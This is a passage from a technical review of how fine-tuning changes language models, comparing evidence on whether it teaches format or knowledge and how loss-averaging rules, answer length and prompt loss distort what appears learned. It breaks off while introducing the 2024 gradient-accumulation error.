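| Intervention | Model | Base accuracy | With intervention | Fine-tuned | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 4.9% | 23.0% | 6% |
| URIAL | Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 17.7% | 32.4% | 43% |
| New last layer | Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| New last layer | Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
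| New last layer | Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Nudging | Llama-2-70B | 10.0% | 46.2% | 48.5% | 94% |
| Nudging | Gemma-2-27B | 6.7% | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86% |

Both tests use the same base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, but URIAL recovers 6% of the gap and the new layer recovers 53%. The 94% left after URIAL therefore can't all be knowledge that fine-tuning added. The 47% left after the new layer may not all be added knowledge either, since some other intervention might recover more.

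The comparison with URIAL isn't quite fair, because Chen and colleagues trained the layer on the chat model's outputs for questions from the same datasets as the tests, including 1,000 from GSM8K. URIAL involved no such training. Training on these outputs also makes it doubtful that the layer learned style alone. The hidden state contains information about the text's content as well as its form. If it already distinguishes the right digit from the wrong one, a change to W can raise the right digit's score. In that case the layer uses knowledge that the base model had but didn't apply.

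The best evidence that a change of style can reproduce the gains of fine-tuning comes from moving an adjustment between models. Hidden states differ from model to model, so Chen and colleagues trained a version that works on the base model's highest token scores. They fitted it to the 7B pair and then applied it to the 13B base model. The 13B model's mathematics accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, while the 7B model's rose only to 11.1%. Since the adjustment was identical, the 13B model's higher score must come from its own pretraining.

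The new layer brought the base model's probabilities almost level with the chat model's over roughly the first ten tokens of the answer, but the two still differed later on. This fits the earlier finding that the start of an answer is mostly a matter of style. An average over only those first few tokens would make the imitation look more complete than it is.

### More examples and higher accuracy

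If alignment only needs to teach a format, a few examples should be enough and further ones should add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by fine-tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples. They trained separate models for mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that require several steps. Performance P kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly according to a power law:

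P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, so a model at 30% would reach about 48%. The law has to break down at some point, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors dropped to a stable level after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. This supports the claim that models learn format first, but contradicts the claim that they learn nothing useful afterward.

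They also compared Llama-3-8b trained on the 1,000 general examples from LIMA with the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers with the prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the first model's in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. Its ratings evidently favored the chatbot style despite the mistakes. The results for URIAL and for training without prompts also rest mainly on scores and win rates from such judges, so they are much better evidence about style than about correctness.

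The extra examples may have made the model more reliable at using a method it had already seen in pretraining, so the power law doesn't show that they added knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Unlike the LIMA model, the model trained on mathematics problems had also practised the layout of such solutions, so format may account for part of the difference between them.

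Fine-tuning can raise a model's score without teaching it the facts being tested. The researchers wrote questions about 100 events from after Llama-3-8b's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After they fine-tuned it on older questions that required several steps of reasoning, it answered 32% correctly, although the fine-tuning data contained nothing about the events. Some answers must have been guessable, and the fine-tuned model was better at producing a plausible one. The researchers also fine-tuned models on the events themselves, and report that models already trained on the reasoning questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did.

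### Measuring the information that tuning needs

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the division into style and knowledge with a count of bits. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that performs at least that well:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use the weights θ of a pretrained model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model would have to be very long, but one that can use a language model may need only a good prompt.

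Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones and used their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. Some programs contain a prompt, and others contain a small set of extra weights. A third type contains compressed training examples, which it unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before answering questions. Ordinary software libraries don't count towards the length.

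The third type of program connects the definition to training loss. It compresses each batch of examples using the model's predictions just before training the model on that batch. The compressed length is the total token loss in bits, which is about 19 for the Darwin answer. Adding up these lengths gives the first part of Donoway and colleagues' formula for excess description length. A shared template takes many bits in the first few examples and hardly any once the model has learned it.

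A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The script itself took up most of those bits, leaving about 1,500 at most for the prompt or examples. A 151-kilobyte program brought the same model to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that.

This makes the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues smaller than it seems. A model may need very little information to reach 72% and a great deal to gain the last few points, so accuracy can keep rising with more examples even though most of the ability came from pretraining. The researchers also tried Chen and colleagues' method of retraining only the output layer on Olmo3-7B. It took a long program and still gave low accuracy, while other methods did better with fewer bits. The linear layer's failure therefore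 shows only that one kind of adjustment wasn't enough. The researchers see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a linear layer can extract it, and the results support them.

The definition has two weaknesses. It sets no limit on how short a program must be or how well it must perform, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree. It also requires a comparison with how long a program would need to be without a pretrained model, which the researchers can't measure.

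The results after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, can also be interpreted in more than one way. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. This fits the view that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. But the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, so post-training may have taught the model part of what a longer program would otherwise have had to supply.

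A short program can also contain new facts. In the invented example of the obscure novel, the base model gives the author's name a probability of one in 100,000, so encoding the name takes 16.6 bits. A thousand such names would take about 2 kilobytes, not counting the questions they answer. A 151-kilobyte program could hold many times that much, so fine-tuning that needs very little information by this measure could still teach a model thousands of facts.

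## Why shared format is learned before individual facts

A model fine-tuned on a thousand authors' names usually learns the template around the names before it learns the names themselves, because every example contains the same template, while each name may appear in only one example.

### How gradients combine in a batch

The gradient of an example's loss gives the change that the example calls for in each of the model's parameters. A training step follows the average gradient of a batch of examples. We can write the gradient of example i as a part s that all the examples share plus a part of its own:

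gᵢ = s + dᵢ

The average over a batch of N examples is then

s + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

Averaging the gradients in a batch of N examples leaves the shared part s unchanged. Suppose the individual parts all have length |d| and are unrelated, meaning at right angles to each other and to s. By Pythagoras, their sum has length √N × |d|, so their average has length |d| / √N. In a batch of 64, this average is an eighth as long as each individual part. If the shared and individual parts of every gradient were equally long, the shared part of the averaged gradient would be eight times as long as the individual part.

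The effect on the loss is more lopsided. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, one step lowers the loss on each example in the batch by about

η × (|s|² + |d|² / N)

All 64 examples help lower a given example's loss through the shared part, but only that example helps through its individual part. If the two parts have equal length, the shared part lowers the loss 64 times as much.

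The template is also trained far more often. One pass through a dataset of 6,400 examples takes 100 batches of 64. Every batch trains the template, while only one batch trains a fact that appears in a single example. Over the whole pass, the shared part lowers the loss on that example 6,400 times as much as the individual part does. This ratio depends on how many examples share the template. Smaller batches would not change it, because they dilute the fact less but train the template in more steps.

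Real ratios will be smaller, because the calculation assumes the gradients stay constant. The gradient from a template token almost disappears once the model predicts the token well, and most of the remaining gradient then comes from the individual parts. Most developers also use optimizers such as Adam, which take relatively larger steps for parameters with small gradients.

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, used this argument to explain why neural networks find general patterns in real data even though they can memorize random labels. He trained a small network on images of handwritten digits after shuffling some of the labels. The network learned the correctly labelled images, which had patterns in common, faster than the mislabelled ones, which it had to memorize case by case. When he had shuffled a quarter or half of the labels, the correctly labelled images contributed most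 of the fall in loss at first, and the mislabelled ones contributed most of it later. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), the argument holds only at the very beginning of training, before the network has fitted most of the examples.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines easy examples as those whose gradients align with the gradients of many other examples. This complicates using fitting speed to judge prior knowledge, because a model may fit an example quickly only because the dataset contains many similar ones.

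### A test with shuffled labels

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, directly tested whether format is learned first. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model, on RTE, a task in which the model answers "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. They also made a copy of the data with the labels shuffled among the examples. From this copy, a model can learn to answer "True" or "False" but not which answer is right.

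The researchers then computed the gradient on the same batch of inputs twice, once with the correct labels and once with the shuffled ones. They compared the two gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the model's last decoder layer, the similarity was close to 1 at step 0, dropped sharply after 300 steps, and was about 0.2 at step 400.

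The derivative of the token loss shows why the two gradients start out similar. Suppose the base model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.01 each. An example labelled "True" pushes the score of "True" up by 0.99 and that of "False" down by 0.01, and an example labelled "False" does the reverse. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the average push is +0.49 on each label, regardless of which examples get which label. Once the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the pushes on each label are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. The model can then lower its loss only by using the input, and shuffled labels don't help it learn to do that.

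The format soon spread to other tasks. After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though the prompt included an example of a proper answer. After 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were also "True" or "False".

Wang and colleagues describe this as happening at the very beginning of fine-tuning, but RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so 300 steps with batches of 64 amount to nearly eight passes through the data. A model might also have learned some individual facts by then.

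The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as training proceeds. Once the model answers many questions correctly, the shuffled labels push it away from those answers, so the gradient from those labels no longer represents format alone. The drop in similarity is good evidence that the model had stopped learning mainly format, but the value of 0.2 doesn't measure how much of the gradient still came from format.

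### Learning the format outside the model

Wang and colleagues used the order of learning to reduce the damage to other tasks. Their method, ProMoT, has two stages:

1. They freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. The soft prompt should absorb the format.
2. They freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and fine-tune the model itself.

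They remove the soft prompt for tasks with a different format. The table gives average scores (0 to 100) on eight tasks not used in training, with one example in the prompt.

| Model | Training task | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 XXL | RTE | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |
| T5.1.1 XXL | RTE | 19.8 | 14.1 | 22.2 |
| mT5 XXL | English–French translation | 17.5 | 9.2 | 18.9 |
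| mT5 XL | English–French translation | 13.6 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| PaLM 8B | English–French translation | 26.1 | 17.8 | 22.4 |

ProMoT prevented the loss in four of the five cases and reduced it by about half for PaLM. It performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the training task. On RTE, mT5 XXL scored 92.8% with ProMoT and 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

The order of the stages was essential. Training the soft prompt and the model together on RTE cut the model's score on trivia questions from 17.6% to 0.75%, while the version of ProMoT tested alongside it scored 17.8%. Adding a fixed random soft prompt didn't help either.

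But the first stage taught more than format. With only the soft prompt, mT5 XXL scored 91.3% on RTE, so it must have been judging the sentences as well as producing valid labels. The translation results are better evidence that the second stage taught something separate from format. After ProMoT training on French, the model's score for translating into German rose from 4.0 to 15.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell to 0.7, and the model tended to answer in French.

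A model can learn the format first even when the format isn't what produces the final improvement. *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on structural mechanics, included a run that kept the usual answer format but shuffled the answers. That model scored close to the base model, so the improvement in the other runs must have come from the content of the answers.

### Gradients in current models

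Wang and colleagues compared gradients on a single dataset. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared them across datasets and in newer models. They rewrote five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting the output of code, in seven answer formats each. The formats belong to three classes: two-way judgments such as "True" or "False", a choice among four options, and JSON, a structured data format. Two datasets could therefore share only their task or only their format.

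Kim and colleagues treat each example's gradient as a signal common to its dataset plus independent noise, which is the same split as s + dᵢ. Noise lowers the cosine between individual examples even when the underlying signals agree, so they correct for it:

similarity of signals = mean cosine between datasets A and B / √(mean cosine within A × mean cosine within B)

For instance, a mean cosine of 0.2 within each dataset and 0.08 between them gives a corrected similarity of 0.4.

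Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a similarity of about 0.4, while those with the same task but different classes of format had a similarity of about zero. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and at every stage tested, from early pretraining to the finished assistant.

This confirms that examples in the same format share a large part of their gradient, as the derivation requires. It doesn't show what a model learns first, because Kim and colleagues measured gradients at fixed points rather than over a fine-tuning run. Their formats also differ in more than wording. Judging whether a proposed answer is true is a different kind of decision from choosing among four options, so some of the similarity within a format may come from the decision. The answers were also mostly very short, so they could contain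 little content.

*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracked the direction of the gradients on held-out examples as Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 general instruction examples. The direction changed substantially in the early steps and then quickly settled. An early phase of format learning would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that the model learns quickly.

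### From common answers to individual facts

A model can also learn which answers are common across examples before it learns any individual fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the researchers measured the loss only on the words that stated them.

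The models first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Their loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach without information about any particular person. They learned who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

Even the loss on content tokens can fall because the model has learned something the answers share. Suppose the training data contains 200 equally common birthplaces, and the model initially gives each a probability of one in 10,000. Learning the list and raising each probability to one in 200 lowers the loss on a birthplace from 9.2 to 5.3 nats, although the model still can't match any person to their birthplace.

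The plateau probably has another cause besides weak gradients for individual facts. During the plateau, the models developed attention patterns that connect an attribute to the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

A pretrained model already has such attention patterns, but new facts were still slow to learn in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on new people, the models forgot much about the old people in the first few hundred steps and learned very little about the new ones until later. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the researchers think the new facts were overwriting the old ones in other layers. These runs had no new format, but experiments on question answering have found that models learn format first and new facts later.

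### Fine-tuning at different stages of pretraining

What a model learns from the same examples also depends on how much pretraining it has had. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, on 6,000 examples per task. They then tested the models with the prompt layout used in fine-tuning, with a written instruction, and with the input alone.

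The performance of early checkpoints depended heavily on the test using the same layout as the training examples. Later checkpoints did about as well with a written instruction as with the matching layout. Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model how to format its response, while further pretraining improves its ability to follow instructions.

They also compared tasks on which the base model improved during pretraining with tasks on which its score stayed flat. These are the average gains from fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score:

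| Pretraining steps | Base model had improved | Base model had not improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| 18,000 | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| 342,000 | 0.004 | 0.286 |
| 505,000 | 0.030 | 0.304 |
| Final version | −0.005 | 0.290 |

On the second group, the later checkpoints scored no better than the earlier ones before fine-tuning but improved far more with it. They must have learned something in pretraining that fine-tuning then brought out.

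Learning to produce valid answers accounts for only part of the improvement from fine-tuning. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the final base model scored zero when it wrote its own answers. When Sun and Dredze instead took the valid label to which the model gave the highest probability, it scored 32.7%, about chance. After fine-tuning it scored 79.2%. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to connect the labels to the meaning of the texts, as well as to produce valid labels.

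The study is only indirect evidence about the order of learning, because it measured performance at the end of each run. Every checkpoint also had the same number of passes through the data, and the early ones might have needed more.

### When the order should change

Using many templates weakens the shared gradient. If 6,400 answers use 100 templates equally often, each template occurs in 64 answers. That is still 64 times as often as a fact that appears once, so a model should learn most of the templates before such facts. This order is doubtful when almost every answer has its own wording, and for free choices of style, such as the turning-point words that Li and colleagues found in reasoning traces.

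Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, measured how much templates interfere with each other by comparing the gradients from the same training example in several templates. The mean cosine similarity was 0.54, and the templates pushed 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. Since these versions had the same content, and usually the same answer, gradients from examples that differ in both template and content are probably less similar.

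A model can learn an unfamiliar format quickly. Before fine-tuning, mT5 XXL never answered multiple-choice science questions with the required letters and scored zero. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 77.2%. A low starting probability makes the initial gradient larger, and every example pushes the model toward the same format. The model is more likely to learn facts first if the format requires an ability it lacks. If every answer had to end with a count of its own letters, a model that couldn't count letters would probably learn many facts before it got the count right. Facts that the base model already knows are another exception, since their loss is low from the start.

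Facts that recur often are learned more like templates. A fact that appears in 640 of 6,400 examples contributes to the gradient about six times per batch. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. But the models then took longer to learn about the rarer people, and they overfitted if the imbalance was too large.

Examples can also share a skill rather than a repeated fact. Every RTE example requires judging whether one sentence follows from another, yet mT5 learned the format before this skill. The format requires the same change for every input, while the skill requires the model to favour "True" for some inputs and "False" for others. A model should still learn a shared skill sooner than thousands of unrelated facts.

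Examples with the same answers can also teach different things. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two datasets with identical answers but different prompts, one of which presented insecure code as educational. Gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. However, the researchers subtracted the mean gradient before comparing, which removes much of what the examples share. The result therefore shows that the prompts made a difference, but it doesn't rule out a common effect from the identical answers.

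## How answer length and loss averaging change what looks learned

A model may learn an answer's template long before it learns the fact inside it, and the loss curve may not show the difference. Whether it does depends largely on answer length and on loss normalization, the rule for combining token losses into one number. One common rule averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, so a token in a 5-token answer counts as much as ten tokens in a 50-token answer. Another rule averages over all tokens equally, regardless of answer length.

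### Four ways to combine token losses

Suppose a batch contains B answers. Answer i has nᵢ tokens, and its token losses add up to Sᵢ. The loss for the batch can then be any of these:

- Sum: L = S₁ + S₂ + … + S_B
- Example mean: L = (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + S_B/n_B) / B
- Token mean: L = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_B) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_B)
- Fixed divisor: L = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_B) / Z, where Z is a constant chosen in advance

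For a batch with one answer of 5 tokens and one of 50, and with Z set to 100, the weights are as follows:

| Rule | Weight of a token in the 5-token answer | Weight of a token in the 50-token answer | Short answer's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Example mean | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Token mean | 0.018 | 0.018 | 9% |
| Fixed divisor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9% |

The example mean counts the two answers equally, so each token in the 5-token answer has ten times the weight of a token in the 50-token answer. The other rules weight all 55 tokens equally, so the long answer counts ten times as much as the short one.

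The same choice comes up in reinforcement learning, where *ARLArena* (2026) describes the example mean and the token mean as the two most common rules. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a case with a 5-token answer whose losses add up to 14 and a 10-token answer whose losses add up to 19. The same predictions give an example mean of 2.35, a token mean of 2.2, and 1.65 when each sum is divided by a fixed length of 10 before averaging.

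A compromise is to divide each answer's summed loss by the square root of its length. The 50-token answer then counts about 3.2 times as much as the 5-token answer. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and vehicles, uses this "square averaging" because the token mean and the example mean may bias training towards longer or shorter responses.

The token mean weights tokens equally within a batch but not across a dataset, because it divides by the batch's token count, which varies. Suppose half the answers in a dataset have 5 tokens, half have 50, and batches of two are drawn at random. A token in a short answer is in a batch of 10 or 55 tokens, so its average weight is 0.059. A token in a long answer is in a batch of 55 or 100 tokens, so its average weight is 0.014, about a quarter as much. In batches of one, the token mean is the same as the example mean, and the difference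 in weight is tenfold. In batches of 64, the difference is about 3%.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) analyses loss averaging for a model that trains on generated answers of random length. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens in each batch changes what the model learns on average, while dividing by a fixed mean length only rescales the loss.

The sum and the fixed divisor differ only by the constant Z, and a different learning rate can make up for that. The developers of *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning base models into assistants, compared several loss types and learning rates and chose a sum with a learning rate of 0.000005. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, also sum the token losses of each answer, then multiply the sum by a weight for the answer's quality. They adjust the learning rate to the number of tokens T in the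 batch, relative to a baseline size BS:

adjusted learning rate = learning rate × √(T / BS)

Ociepa and colleagues adjust the learning rate to the number of tokens in each batch, so a batch with four times the baseline number gets twice the learning rate. They introduced this adjustment to give each instruction a consistent influence despite varying lengths.

### The rule for training and the rule for reporting

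A training program uses one of these rules to calculate gradients, but researchers can report the results under another. Switching the training rule from the token mean to the example mean gives short answers more influence on the parameters and produces a different model. Switching the reporting rule changes only the reported loss. Anyone who has saved the individual token losses can recalculate it under every rule without training again.

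The rule for computing the loss in training is easy to confuse with the rule for reporting it, because most training programs plot the same loss that they minimize. When someone changes the training rule, the plotted curve changes both because the model learns differently and because the loss is calculated differently. Comparing training rules therefore requires scoring all the models under one reporting rule. When Shi and colleagues compared training with and without a loss on the prompts, they scored both models on the answers alone.

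### One fact in two answers

As an invented example, suppose a fact takes a single token, to which the base model assigns a probability of about 5%, a loss of 3.0 nats. In one training example, the fact is the whole answer. In another, it sits among 29 template tokens with a loss of 1.0 nats each. Training then lowers the loss on each template token to 0.05 nats and leaves the fact token's loss at 3.0.

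| Reported loss | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 30-token answer, mean over its tokens | 1.07 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Both answers, example mean | 2.03 | 1.57 | 23% |
| Both answers, token mean | 1.13 | 0.24 | 79% |

The mean loss on the 30-token answer falls by 86%, although the model still gives the fact a probability of 5%. By the share-of-fall formula, the template accounts for the entire fall. A researcher who counted an answer as learned once its mean loss dropped below 0.2 nats would count the 30-token answer but not the one-token answer, even though the model gives the fact the same 5% probability in both.

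The summed loss on the long answer falls from 32 to 4.45 nats, the same 86% fall as in the mean, so dividing by length doesn't cause it. The problem is that both the sum and the mean include the template. Normalization matters when the two answers are combined into a single figure. For the same two models and answers, the last two rows of the table show a fall of 23% under the example mean and 79% under the token mean.

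If training instead lowers the loss on the fact to 0.05 nats and leaves the loss on the template unchanged, the loss falls by 98% for the one-token answer but by only 9% for the 30-token answer. Answer length can therefore hide that a model has learned a fact, or make it look as if the model has learned one when it hasn't.

Changing the reporting rule can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A is the one in the table, which has learned the template but not the fact. Model B has a loss of 0.5 nats on the fact in both answers, a probability of 61%, but still has a loss of 0.6 nats on each template token. Model A has the lower token mean, at 0.24 nats compared with 0.59, while model B has the lower example mean, at 0.55 nats compared with 1.57. The example mean correctly identifies the model that has learned the fact here, but only because one of the answers has no template.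 With two 30-token answers, model A would have the lower loss under both rules.

The averaging rule used in training also affects how strongly the model is pushed to learn a fact. The push on the fact token's score is 1 − p, or 0.95, before any weighting. With the token mean, the push is 0.95/31, or 0.03, in each answer. With the example mean, it is 0.48 in the one-token answer and 0.016 in the 30-token answer, so training on the short answer pushes the fact thirty times as hard. The example mean therefore slows the learning of facts in long answers, whose mean loss falls early because of their templates. A researcher who looked only at the loss on each answer could conclude that the model learned the long answer first when it was learning the fact in the short one.

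### Exact match and long answers

Exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right, has the opposite bias. If a model gets each token right with probability a, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it gets all n tokens right is

P(all right) = aⁿ

At 90% accuracy per token, a 3-token answer is fully right 73% of the time and a 12-token answer 28% of the time. To get the 12-token answer right 73% of the time, the model would need 97.4% accuracy per token. The model therefore seems to have learned the short answer much better, even though its accuracy per token is the same for both answers and its mean token loss could be too.

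Exact match depends on the summed loss, because a model that samples from its predictions generates a given answer with probability e to the power of minus that sum. A mean loss of 0.105 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 per token, adds up to 0.32 nats over 3 tokens and 1.26 nats over 12, so the probability of generating the whole answer is about 0.73 for the shorter answer and 0.28 for the longer one. Exact match reflects this effect of length, which averaging the loss over tokens removes.

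Tokens in real answers are rarely independent, which usually makes the penalty for length smaller than the formula suggests. Once a model has produced "Charles", it will almost always get "Darwin" right. If the first three tokens of a 12-token book title determine the other nine, the model gets the whole title right about as often as it gets the first three right. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, and the other 90% are fully right at any length.

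Exact-match scores also depend on the decoding method. In the 30-token answer above, each template token has a probability of about 0.95 after training. A model that samples its answers would reproduce all 29 template tokens only 23% of the time, so it would usually fail an exact-match test even if it had learned the fact perfectly. With greedy decoding, it would reproduce the whole template, and exact match would depend only on whether the fact had become the most probable token in its position.

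Even then, exact match may reject a correct answer because of its wording. For example, "It was Charles Darwin" doesn't match "The answer is Charles Darwin". Checking only the name avoids this problem and removes most of the influence of length, although the model still has to get more tokens right for a long name than for a short one.

### Loss on the prompt

Counting prompt tokens towards the loss increases the number of tokens counted in each example, often by a large factor. Suppose a prompt has 24.7 tokens for every answer token, and training lowers the loss on each answer token from 2.0 to 0.2 nats while the loss on each prompt token stays at 2.0. The mean over the answer falls by 90%, but the mean over prompt and answer together falls from 2.0 to 1.93, or about 4%. Two loss curves are therefore not comparable if only one includes the prompts.

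Shi and colleagues used a set of science texts in which the prompts are 24.7 times as long as the answers. Including the prompts in the loss helped models trained on these texts more than models trained on Tulu V2, a general collection where the prompts are about half as long as the answers. On AlpacaEval 1.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, including the prompts raised the win rate of Llama-2-7B from 4.4% to 9.8% when it was trained on one dataset with long prompts and brief answers. When it was trained on the LIMA data, which has long answers, the win rate barely changed, from 33.1% to 32.9%.

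Datasets differ in more than length, so Shi and colleagues also took samples of various sizes from Tulu V2, keeping prompts about ten times as long as answers in each. The gain from the prompt loss grew as the number of examples shrank. This comparison separates the effects of dataset size and length ratio better than the first one, though all the samples came from a single collection.

Including the prompts in the loss also made the training answers look harder to learn. On LIMA, the model trained this way had a mean loss of 1.45 nats on the training answers, compared with 1.37 for the model trained on answers alone. On new examples from Tulu V2, the first model had the lower loss, 1.17 compared with 1.32. Shi and colleagues counted only the answer tokens in all four figures, so the difference can't come from which tokens were counted. The model with the higher training loss also copied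 the training answers less closely. Comparing the two models by how fast they fit the training answers would make the one that generalized better look like the slower learner.

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* summarizes a 2024 study by Huerta-Enochian and Ko, who also found that a small weight on prompt tokens helped when the answers were short but made little difference when they were long.

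*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* tested six loss weights from 0 to 1 for prompt tokens and the same six for answer tokens, giving 35 settings after excluding the one where both are zero. The researchers trained one model per setting for each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset, 525 models in all. The best setting scored about 6.6% higher on average than ordinary fine-tuning, which was never the best of the 35.

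This is weaker evidence against ordinary fine-tuning than it seems. The average gain compares the best of 35 runs, chosen by its benchmark scores, with a single run, so chance alone would produce some gain. If all 35 settings were equally good, any given one would have about a 65% chance of never coming first in the 15 combinations. The results for individual benchmarks favour leaving the prompts out of the loss. A prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of 75 cases (43%), although only 5 of the 35 settings use it. Some of the gains are probably too large to be due to chance. Mistral-7B, trained on a cleaned version of the Alpaca data, went from an average score of 53.2 to 64.0 with weights of 0.6 for the prompt and 0.4 for the answer.

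The loss formula in this study also changes the effect of the weights, because it divides the total by the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. Raising the prompt weight from 0 to 0.2 therefore adds all the prompt tokens to the divisor. If prompts are ten times as long as answers, each answer token then has only an eleventh of its previous influence on the loss, even if its nominal weight is still 1. When the prompt weight is zero, lowering the answer weight from 1 to 0.4 multiplies the whole loss by 0.4. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor, so the ratio of the two weights probably matters far more than either weight alone.

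### Batches of similar length

Shorter answers in a batch need padding, which wastes computation. Grouping answers of similar length reduces the waste, but it also changes how much each token counts under the token mean. A token counts more in a batch of short answers than in a batch of long ones, because the loss is averaged over fewer tokens.

Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, found a case where this explained an apparent benefit of grouping by length. They trained a model with 87 million parameters on recorded speech, which a program called Mimi had converted into tokens. In one set of runs every batch was random. In another, the batches in the first pass through the data contained recordings of similar length, and later batches were random. The model's perplexity on held-out speech, averaged over eight runs of each kind, was as follows:

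| Loss used in training | Random batches | Grouped in the first pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 31.857 | 31.682 | −0.175 |
| Fixed divisor | 31.856 | 31.880 | +0.024 |

Grouping seemed to help with the token mean, but the benefit disappeared with a fixed divisor, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Changing the rule had almost no effect on the runs with random batches, since those batches all had about the same number of tokens. Grouping made the number of tokens per batch vary much more, so under the token mean a token in one of the shortest recordings had on average 2.9 times the weight of a token in one of the longest.

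Song and colleagues evaluated every model on the same held-out tokens under the same rule, so the lower perplexity must mean that the training rule changed what the model learned. But the improvement came from giving more weight to short recordings early in training, and someone who hadn't tried the fixed divisor would have credited the grouping instead.

Other comparisons support this explanation. Two other programs for converting speech produced sequences of more uniform length, and with these, grouping made no significant difference. Song and colleagues also tested whether training on short recordings first helps, as some earlier work on speech had suggested. They kept the contents of each batch the same and changed only the order of the batches. Putting the short recordings first in the initial pass had no clear effect, but doing so in every pass raised perplexity by 0.65.

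The token mean gave a small improvement, about 0.0055 nats per token. The study covers only one small model trained on speech, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be when fine-tuning a text model. Fine-tuning data often varies more in length than these recordings, which Song and colleagues cut into pieces of at most 257 tokens. If a model fits short answers sooner than long ones, a researcher would need to rule out the change in weighting as the cause before concluding that the model had learned the short ones before fine-tuning.

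### The gradient-accumulation error

In October 2024, developers discovered that several widely used training libraries had been averaging the loss differently from how users expected. The error was in gradient accumulation, a way to train with large batches on limited memory. The program splits a batch into mini-batches, computes the gradient for each one and adds the gradients up before updating the model. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

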